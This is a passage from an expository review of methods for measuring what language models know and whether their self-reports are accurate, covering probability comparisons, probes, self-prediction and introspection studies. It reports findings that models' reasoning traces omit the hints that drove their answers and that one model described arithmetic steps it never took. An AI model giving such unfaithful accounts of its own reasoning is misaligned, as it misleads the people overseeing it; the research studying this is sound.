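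Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. When they sampled more traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose steadily, reaching nearly 90% after 16 traces for Gemma-3-4B but staying below 50% for the other two small models. They take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But if each trace has a fixed chance $p$ of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ traces is $1-(1-p)^k$, which always rises with $k$. A 13% chance per trace would be enough to reach 89% after 16. Their judge is also unreliable for single traces, since only 36% of the mentions it found were real according to their own annotation. For the metadata and the black squares, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention in the small models, so those omissions look more systematic.

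So a trace can be informative but still leave out the part that would explain why a model answered "pork". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that discourages the direct route from prompt to answer and sends the relevant information through the trace. In its experiments on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, shortcuts became easier to see in the trace, and in some settings the models also followed wrong hints less often. Such training would be harder on commonsense questions, because models can often answer them correctly without using the trace.

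## Measuring what a model knows and comparing it with what it says it knows

A model's answer can depend on a statement it doesn't hold. In the last section, a hypothetical model answered "corn" after reading "Cows produce corn", although it showed no other sign of holding that claim. To find out whether a model holds that cows produce milk, researchers need evidence other than the statement itself. They can compare sentence probabilities, ask reworded and related questions, have the model judge its own answers, or train a classifier on its internal activations. These methods often give different results, so whether a report such as "I know this" counts as accurate can depend on which one researchers use.

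### The probability of a true sentence and a false one

The simplest standard compares the probability of a true sentence with that of a minimally changed false one, such as "Cows produce milk" and "Cows produce juice". On its own, a sentence's probability also reflects its length, how common its words are and how the model splits them into tokens. Comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels most of this. Both start with "Cows produce", so, ignoring the full stop,

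$$\log P(\text{Cows produce milk})-\log P(\text{Cows produce juice})=\log\frac{p(\text{milk}\mid\text{Cows produce})}{p(\text{juice}\mid\text{Cows produce})}$$

If the model gives "milk" a probability of 0.30 and "juice" 0.001, the difference is about 5.7, and the model passes.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, ran this test on everyday events with three open 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without further training to follow instructions. The models preferred sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93% to 97% of pairs. When the reversed sentence was unlikely rather than impossible, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they preferred the more plausible sentence in 71% to 82% of pairs.

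Asking the models directly worked less well. Two of the three did no better than chance with any of the four prompts, and Mistral's results depended on the wording. On the pairs with an unlikely reversal, its instruction-trained version chose the more plausible sentence 84% of the time when it saw both. When it judged each sentence separately, it got both right for only 46% of the pairs (guessing would give 25%). *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had earlier compared the two methods on 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and on three other sets. According to Kauf and colleagues, probabilities were on average the better indicator there too. The two methods may also measure partly different things. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald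 and Hu, 2025) found that both were accurate on grammar but agreed only weakly with each other.

Sentence probabilities reflect what people write as well as what is true. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens all the time but is too obvious to mention. A low probability for "Cows breathe" would therefore be poor evidence that a model doesn't know it.

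A model can also prefer a word just because it fits the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on pairs of sentences, one describing an odd but possible event and the other an impossible one. In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence contained the word more closely related to the topic. For example, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" (possible) or from "the brake" (impossible, but related to cars). Every model scored at or below chance on these pairs, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

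Passing the test with milk and juice could also mean only that "milk" often appears near "cows". A harder pair would be "Adult cows drink water" and "Adult cows drink milk", where the false sentence has the word more closely related to cows. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) deals with this problem by also varying the context. One could adapt the idea by putting "The bucket is full of milk" or "The bucket is empty" before "It is heavy" or "It is light". Each second sentence fits only one of the contexts, so a general preference for "heavy" can't produce the right choice both times.

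The result also depends on which false sentence the experimenter picks. "Cows produce methane" is true, and a model might well rank it above "Cows produce sand" but not above "Cows produce cheese".

### Rewording the question and asking about related facts

A model that holds a fact should answer a question about it the same way regardless of wording, and it should get closely related questions right. Calderon and colleagues used this kind of standard, counting a fact as known only if the model answered two differently worded questions in each direction.

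Rewording a question can't by itself reveal that a model relies on a simple association. A model that links cows with milk will answer "milk" to both "What do cows produce?" and "What does a dairy farmer get from cows?" Asking what adult cows drink may reveal the association, if the model answers "milk" again. But a wrong answer to a related question is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the original fact (cows produce milk) but not the related one (bulls don't).

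Requiring every answer to be right also makes slips look like ignorance. Suppose a model that holds a fact still answers each question about it correctly only 95% of the time. If the slips are independent, it will pass a four-question test only 81% of the time.

### Judging its own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's judgement agrees with the answer it wrote.

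If the researchers only asked a model whether its own answer was correct, a model that called everything correct would count as perfectly consistent. For quiz questions, they therefore had the model write one correct answer and one misleading one, then choose between them in a new prompt that showed both in random order. The model counted as consistent if it picked the answer it had offered as correct. In their example, the model is asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, offers "Walter" as correct and "John" as misleading, then picks "Walter". For other tasks, the researchers asked for both a right and a wrong answer and had the model label each as true or false.

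GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of the quiz questions, but averaged 75.8% over five tasks, including the quiz, arithmetic and changing the style of a text. None of the tasks used commonsense benchmarks. The smaller Alpaca-30B was consistent on 79.9% of the quiz questions, where guessing would give 50%. If it guessed whenever it didn't recognize its own answer, it recognized about 60% of its answers.

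Consistency is also easy to train. After Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent responses, without an answer key, its average consistency across all the tasks rose from 60% to 93%. Its answers and judgements also became more accurate, so the training did more than make them agree. But the training data would also have included any wrong answer that the model judged correct.

This standard has another drawback for testing self-reports. The judgement is also a response to a prompt, so it may share a bias with the report, such as a tendency to say yes. If both are wrong for the same reason, they will agree and the report will look accurate.

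### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They run the model on questions paired with correct and incorrect answers, record its activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The probe can then score answers to new questions.

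Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than their outputs show. They first needed a measure that works for any way of scoring answers. Let $C$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, including different names for the same thing, $W$ the plausible wrong answers, and $S$ the score. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

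$$K_q=\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1\left[S(q,c)>S(q,w)\right]$$

The full definition averages $K_q$ over all wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question because using more would have taken too much computation. The definition also leaves out related facts. Under it, a model would count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France even if the model didn't hold that Paris is in France.

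The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if the model never produced it. They say a model has hidden knowledge when a probe that scores answers from the model's activations ranks them better than any score based on its output probabilities. The probe scored higher than the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

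In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. These missing answers limit the probe's practical use. Using it to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Five verdicts on one self-report

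One question in *Inside-Out* asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Suppose Gemma-2-9B reported, "I know that Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58." Only the scores in the table are real.

| Standard | What the scores show | Verdict on the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of writing the answer | "BMW" 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, "Volvo Buses" almost 0 | Wrong |
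| The same, averaged per token | "BMW" 0.873, "Volvo" 0.110, "Volvo Buses" 0.001 | Wrong |
| Judging its own answer | Most likely writes "BMW", then calls it true with probability 0.941 | Wrong, because it holds "BMW" |
| Judging each possible answer | "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie at 0.980 | Undecided |
| Probe | "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080, best wrong answer 0.065 | Right |

The third row uses the naive version of the consistency test, which is weak here because the model also rates several incompatible answers as true. The stricter version would make the model choose between "BMW" and a rival answer. If its choice followed the separate scores, it would pick "BMW" over "Volvo" (0.941 to 0.926) but "Volvo Buses" (0.980) over "BMW", so even this one standard would give different results depending on the rival.

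The opposite report, "I don't know who makes it", would be accurate by the first two standards but wrong by the probe. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of your tongue. If the probe is right, the most accurate report might be "I'd recognize the answer, but I can't produce it", though the tie with "BMW Group" casts doubt on that too.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden

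A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be less hidden than it seems. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked the very small Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises, and the model answered "yes" every time.

Given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, a probe scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time. The model's own preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid one about 89% of the time, but it never fell low enough to produce a "no". On average, it was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change. When the researchers moved that point, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the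 prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than one point.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K_q$ depends only on how the answers to one question rank against each other, and adding the same amount to all their scores leaves the ranking unchanged. A different finding by Villuri and colleagues could matter more. When models had to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but *Inside-Out* trained its probe with the model's top answers as correct examples and answers sampled more randomly as wrong ones. If the two groups differed in form, that difference could explain some of the probe's success.

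Neither study used commonsense items, and extending the method to them would be difficult. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions with a single unambiguous answer. A commonsense question such as "What comes from cows?" has many good answers, so researchers would first have to decide which answers belong in $C$ and which in $W$.

### What a plausibility checker can show

Vera, the model that Liu and colleagues used to filter Rainier's statements, can't measure what another model knows, although it was built for commonsense and might seem an easier standard. If Vera gives "Cows produce milk" a high score, the sentence is probably true. But the score comes from Vera's own parameters and would be the same whether the sentence came from Crystal, Llama or a person, so it can't show which of them knows that cows produce milk. Gemma's own judgement of the sentence is at least evidence about what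 Gemma knows.

The difference matters most for false beliefs. A model that predicts that bats ignore light, however the prompt is worded, could accurately report, "I hold that bats are blind." Vera should give "Bats are blind" a low score, which would show that the belief is wrong even though the model reported it accurately.

Vera also misjudges whether some statements are true. Liu and colleagues collected 27 commonsense errors that people had reported from ChatGPT and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera caught 74% of the errors, and 91% of the statements it flagged were wrong. One error it caught was the claim that a marble would sink in mercury because it is less dense, which it gave a score of 0.04. It gave the corrected version 0.96.

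Those percentages mean that Vera caught 20 errors and wrongly flagged two correct statements. The published examples include two such mistakes, so these are probably the only ones. Both statements use the word "impossible", one about a lunar eclipse following a solar eclipse the next day and the other about drawing a diagonal in a triangle. Vera scored them at 0.48 and 0.28, but scored the false versions with "possible" at 0.86 and 0.80. This fits the researchers' warning that Vera isn't very robust to negation or paraphrase.

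### Whose common sense is in the answer key

Vera learned what is plausible partly from the answer keys of commonsense datasets. An answer key relies on people agreeing about what is obvious, and they often don't. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) analysed ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people in the United States. For each statement they rated, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it.

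The researchers gave each statement a score that combines agreement with awareness of it. If $d$ is the share of people who agree and $a$ the share who correctly predict the majority view, the score is

$$m=\sqrt{|2d-1|\;a}$$

Of 22 people, 19 agreed that experience is imperative to run a country and 21 expected others to agree, which gives the statement a score of 0.83. If opinion had split evenly, the score would have been zero no matter how well people predicted each other's answers.

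When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.60. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because each half had only about a dozen raters per statement. With the usual correction for doubling the number of raters, the full sample's scores would have a reliability of about 0.75. The choice of statements also affects how much people agree. The collection includes aphorisms and campaign emails, and nearly two thirds of it counted as opinion. Facts scored about 9 points higher than opinions on a scale of 100, so people surely disagree much less about simple facts, such as whether cows produce milk.

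Benchmarks have this problem too. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the labels. So when a model gets an item wrong, it may lack the knowledge, or its answer may just differ from that of whoever wrote the key. A high score shows agreement with the people who wrote the key, and most other people may not agree with them.

Measured against the majority of raters, 25 of 35 models, some of them leading systems, did worse than the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people. (People had a slight advantage because their own ratings counted towards the majority, but the results held up under another calculation meant to remove it.)

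Disagreement among people matters less if the model reports only that it believes a statement. Its probabilities and other answers can show whether it believes that success is mostly showing up, even if half the population disagrees. If the model says it knows this, it also claims that the statement is true, and checking that claim requires a standard of truth. Researchers also have to ask for the model's own view. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the aphorism but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it, so asking whether the aphorism is common sense could elicit either its own view or its prediction.

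### Acting on confidence

Researchers can also test whether a model knows when it is right. The best-known early work is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Villuri and colleagues credit it with showing that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct. One method from that work shows the model an answer and reads the probability it gives to the word "True". This method produced the fourth row of the Volvo table, and it ranked answers better than the other output scores in every setting of *Inside-Out*.

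A model's confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't show self-knowledge. A model that gets 70% of its questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a way to test whether models can tell what they know from what they don't, without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, the model first answers a set of questions so that the researchers know which ones it gets right. Later it sees the same questions again and either answers each one or hands it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The model's goal is for the team to get as many right as possible, so it should hand over the questions it would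 get wrong.

The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy on GPQA by more than chance would predict, but only two did on SimpleQA. The answer format explained much of this difference. When the researchers added answer options to SimpleQA, several models that had failed succeeded, and removing the options from GPQA made the game much harder.

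A model can also fail the game by answering too rarely or too often, even if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between the model's choice to answer and whether it had been right the first time. A score of 1 means it always chose correctly, and 0 means its choices were unrelated to whether it had been right. Most models scored clearly above zero, but the highest score was 0.32.

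Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and then chooses to answer 50 of them. A score of 0.32 would mean that it keeps 33 of the 50 it can answer and hands over 33 of the 50 it can't, making 66 good decisions where random choices would give about 50. Even this may overstate the model's self-knowledge, because it could use outward signs of difficulty, such as question length. After the researchers controlled for some of these signs, Grok-3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two Claude Sonnet models still showed a significant relationship on all four versions of the question sets.

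The Delegate Game didn't include commonsense items either. Errors in the answer key for such items would lower the score of a model that knows itself well. If a quarter of the marks were wrong and the errors were evenly spread, a model in the example above that always knew whether its answer was true would score only 0.5.

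## Whether the report uses access that an outsider lacks

A model that writes "I hold that cows produce milk" is almost certainly right, but an outsider could predict this just as well, because nearly every model holds it. A model's self-reports show privileged access only if they are more accurate than an outsider's predictions about that model.

A self-report can also sound right but be wrong. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One of the internal mechanisms that led to the correct answer signalled a sum near 92. When asked how it had computed the sum, the model left this out and described steps it hadn't taken. It could write that description without any access to its own workings.

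### Comparing a model with an outsider

The simplest test is to give a second model the same information and ask it to report on the first. Song and colleagues did this with the temperature reports that Comșa and Shanahan accepted as introspection. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models then judged the same sentences. No model did better than guessing, and the model that wrote a sentence judged it no better than the others did.

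Temperature is an odd choice for a test of a model's self-knowledge. In an earlier study of grammar and word prediction, Song and colleagues used something closer to knowledge, a model's preference between two sentences. They measured this preference in two ways. One measure, $\Delta\text{Direct}$, is the difference between the sentences' log probabilities, as in the comparison of milk and juice.

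The other measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from a prompt such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" It is the log probability of answering "1" minus that of answering "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has access to its own preferences, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should match its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ better than it matches another model's $\Delta\text{Direct}$.

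But it could match better merely because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. The researchers needed outsiders that were almost the same model. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers training started from. They also measured how closely each pair of models agreed in $\Delta\text{Direct}$ and checked whether being the same model improved the match beyond the effect of that similarity.

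The models' answers showed no sign of access that an outsider lacks. The grammar test used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since an item that every model gets right can't show which model's preference an answer reflects. Models' answers and probabilities were both accurate, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers matched its near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own, and correlations with unrelated models' probabilities were only about 0.03 lower.

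The word-prediction experiment tested models on which of two words better continued a text. Two of its four datasets came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two consisted of grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, where no answer is correct, so models can't agree just by all being right. Models showed no self-advantage on any of the four datasets, and a separate analysis of the largest models found none either.

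This is good evidence against a strong self-advantage in these models, but weaker evidence against a small one. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.95 with its twin's. Even if the answers draw only on the model's own probabilities, they will correlate with the twin's at 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, a difference of only about 0.01. OLMo was also the only family with such twins, and those models had just 7 or 13 billion parameters.

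Less similar models leave more room for a difference between how well a model's answers match its own probabilities and how well they match another model's. After adjusting for similarity, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected from the other pairs. The adjustment assumes a linear relation, and a model paired with itself is at the extreme of the similarity range, so the negative result may be an artefact. Even so, it doesn't support privileged access.

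### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a different result after training models to make self-reports. They asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without a reasoning trace. Because the question asked for a property of the response, the model couldn't succeed just by completing the text.

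The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both models on types of task that neither had been trained on.

| Model to predict | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Outsider, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
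| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so it can't come from one model being generally more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. For GPT-3.5, the self-advantage was less than one point.

The table also helps reconcile this result with the one on grammar. Before training, each model predicted its own behaviour less accurately than the trained outsider predicted it. If the models had useful access to their own behaviour, they made little use of it until they were trained to.

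Two further experiments make it unlikely that the models had simply memorized facts about themselves. In one, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

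The other experiment measured calibration. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". The training data included only the most likely behaviour, so it contained no direct information about these probabilities. Self-prediction training still cut Llama's average error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

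The ability was narrow, however. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or how long a response would be. (*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a similar failure by DeepSeek-R1 to monitor the length of its reasoning traces.) Llama also had no advantage over an outsider on the task where self-knowledge would have mattered most to a user, which was predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, the outsider, was right 76.5% of the time.

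Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, single out another positive result as the best controlled. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. They set at random how much each person cared about five features and never stated these weights in the training data. When they later asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. A version without this training couldn't guess the weights (a correlation of 0.10). So a model can report its preferences fairly accurately before anyone trains it to do so, at least when training has just given it those preferences.

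### Why the results differ

Training is the most obvious difference, but Song and colleagues also point out that Binder's team didn't control for similarity between the models beyond giving both the same training examples. Testing in both directions rules out a difference in general ability, but each model still resembles itself more than it resembles the other, so another model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

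How much this matters depends on how the trained models succeed. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which the model internally computes "Fuji" and then reads off its second letter. The model needs no stored facts about itself to do this. Another model could get the right answer from its own response if it would also write "Fuji", but not if it would write "Everest". The self-advantage should therefore shrink as two models become more alike. That fits the large gap between Llama and GPT-4o and the absence of one between near-identical OLMo models.

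Self-simulation also raises a problem with the definition of privileged access. The outsider in Binder's experiment had to predict Llama's behavior without running it. In their temperature study, Song and colleagues allow a third party any method that takes no more computation than the model's own report, and a third party can usually run the model. Giving Llama the prompt about Mount Fuji and reading the second letter takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it. By that standard, even a perfect self-simulation provides no information that an outsider couldn't get. But an outsider who can see only the question can't get that information, and a user deciding whether to trust one answer is often in that position.

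Some models seem to predict themselves better than other models predict them, even without being trained to do so. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name a later word of their own response, forecast their choice in a moral dilemma, identify which of five similar questions had produced a response, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. Self-predictions were better on average than other models' predictions (p = 0.021). But the comparison used the average of several other models rather than one very similar model, so the others could have done worse because they differ from the model they were predicting.

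One of their experiments shows how a model can report on itself correctly without inspecting itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with randomly chosen words. It then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" about those questions, though it had never trained on that form. The new prompt repeated the old question, which probably triggered the word the model had learned to give.

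### The same test with commonsense questions

The main difficulty with testing commonsense is that capable models agree on most of it. A useful test would need items on which two models of similar ability disagree, which would extend the filter Song and colleagues used for grammar. Suppose that in most wordings of a question, model A predicts that a bat will ignore a lamp and model B predicts that it will react. The models couldn't both report their own predictions correctly by relying only on general knowledge of what models tend to believe.

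1. The experimenter puts each yes-or-no question to both models in eight wordings and checks the probabilities of matching true and false sentences. Four of the wordings serve to pick out the questions on which A and B disagree.
2. From these, the experimenter keeps equal numbers on which A is right and on which B is right.
3. In a new conversation, each model reports what it would answer and what the other would answer.
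4. The experimenter scores the reports against the four wordings that played no part in choosing the questions.
5. A copy of B trains on A's answers to other questions and then predicts A's answers to these.

Step 2 balances the questions A gets right and wrong because a model that just states the truth would otherwise appear to know its own beliefs. If A were right on 80% of the chosen questions, an outsider could match A's beliefs 80% of the time by reporting the facts. When A is right on half the questions, that strategy scores 50%. Step 4 uses fresh wordings because some of the disagreements will be caused by the original wording and will disappear when the question is asked differently.

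If A then matched its own answers 70% of the time and the trained copy of B matched them 58% of the time, the self-advantage would be 12 percentage points. Repeating the test with a model very similar to A would show how much of this advantage was due to resemblance. The questions would need careful checking, because those on which two good models disagree are likely to include some that are ambiguous or wrongly marked in the answer key. Balancing the questions by truth requires a reliable key.

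According to Binder and colleagues, the research closest to theirs tests whether a model can predict that it will answer a factual question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions by another model, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive. The models were about as capable as GPT-3. Such predictions also depend on the correct answer, which a model cannot access directly.

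### Labels taken from inside the model

In other experiments, a model reports on its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person sentences about everyday moral situations. In one, the speaker told her crying baby that she loved her, and in another she told the baby that she hated her. The researchers measured how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction as it read each sentence, and converted this to a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences and had it label a new one, without telling it what the labels meant.

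Llama-3.1-8B did this best when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour. It did worse, but often still better than chance, with directions that had no clear meaning. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to conflicting beliefs. A typical prompt says that the artist George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked. The model has learned that he worked in Paris, so its stored belief conflicts with the one in the prompt.

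To see which belief is stronger, the researchers copy an internal vector from the model's answer into a separate prompt that begins "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the model goes on to write about Paris, they count Paris as present in that vector. The dominance of a belief $b$ is the share of vectors in which it is present:

$$\mathrm{BD}(b)=\frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^{\ell},b)$$

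Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\psi$ is 1 if the belief appears in the resulting text and 0 if it doesn't. With 10 tokens and 20 layers, there are 200 vectors. Finding Paris in 90 of them and London in 30 would give dominances of 0.45 and 0.15, a difference of 0.30 in favour of Paris.

For Gemma-3-27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the stored belief when the prompt contained only the question. Adding a bare assertion of the wrong answer lowered it to −0.35. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same change lowered the median from 0.61 to 0.21, so the difference usually still favoured the stored belief. Strengthening the weaker belief inside the network moved the answer's score in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases.

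For the self-report, the researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 questions with these labels, and had it label new ones. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma and Llama scored between 0.42 and 0.54. The items closest to commonsense were Winograd sentences, where a model has to work out, for example, whether "it" means the bee or the flower. On these, Gemma scored 0.39 and 0.43 for the two beliefs, and Llama scored 0.34 to 0.35, barely above chance.

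The label comes from an earlier run in which the model reasoned and answered. In the reporting task, the model only reads the question. So even when the model gives the correct label, it is predicting what would happen inside it if it answered, and it could make that prediction from the question alone.

### Predicting the labels from the input

Singh and colleagues tested whether a model's report uses access that an outsider lacks. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors that a model looks up for each word before any further processing. These vectors contain nothing about how the words combine. For the belief test, the classifiers received the vectors for only two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London", and nothing in this input showed that the prompt contained a conflict.

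| Who predicts the label | Llama, stored belief | Llama, supplied belief | Gemma, stored belief | Gemma, supplied belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier (subject and supplied answer) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier (true and supplied answers) | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers match or beat the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect something as simple as how common a name is, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably and are less likely to abandon them.

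The comparison wasn't quite even, because a classifier could train on as many as 450 examples while the model saw 30, and the classifier's word vectors came from the model under test. The original conclusion still remains unsupported, since the labels can be predicted without access to the state they describe. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the same information as the classifier. One could test this by checking whether the model's reports still help to predict the label once the classifier's prediction is known.

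The comparison was fairer for the moral sentences, because the classifiers had as many examples as the model. Again using only the initial word vectors, they did at least as well as the model on labels from the strongest direction in the activations. In another control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

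The shuffled version shows that the original success depended on the sentences' moral content. It is a weaker test of introspection in general, because people can't report arbitrary patterns of firing in their own brains either, yet they can often say what they believe.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations. But in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) found no reliable control when they made models repeat a fixed sentence, so that the text gave no clue to the target.

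Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They inserted a vector for the supplied belief while the model was labelling a question and left the text unchanged, so a report based only on the text shouldn't change. But Gemma's share of "high" labels for the supplied belief rose from 17% to 47% on factual questions. Llama's labels shifted on factual questions but not on Winograd sentences.

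Singh and colleagues answer that the inserted vector may have changed the model's representation of the name, which the model was using to guess. This seems right. If a model labels "London" as high because London is a famous city, strengthening "London" could raise the label without the model detecting which belief was stronger. The experiment shows only that the report depends on an internal state, which is true of everything a model writes.

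### Detecting a change and representing a state

In concept injection, experimenters add a vector for a concept such as "democracy" to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that Claude models sometimes did. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced this in large open models, but found that the models could often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too, which suggests that they detect something unusual rather than a change to their activations.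 Even perfect detection wouldn't show that a model can report what it knows about cows, because detecting a disturbance is a different task from reporting the content of an undisturbed state.

Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation *of* the model's state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold could be very reliable, and its reports would depend on something a reader can't see in the input. But it would lack such a representation, like a thermostat whose metal strip bends with the temperature without representing the temperature to anything.

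They compare the distinction to one in programming. Every program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A model that answers "milk" uses its knowledge about cows, but to meet the second condition, it would also have to represent that it has this knowledge.

Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest three kinds of supporting evidence: the internal signal works across different cases of the same thing, other processes use it, and it can be distinguished from whatever cue triggers it. For commonsense, a signal meaning "I don't hold this" should appear for questions about bats as well as eggs, and should make the model hedge or hand the question over. It should not appear when the model can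 answer a question that contains rare words.

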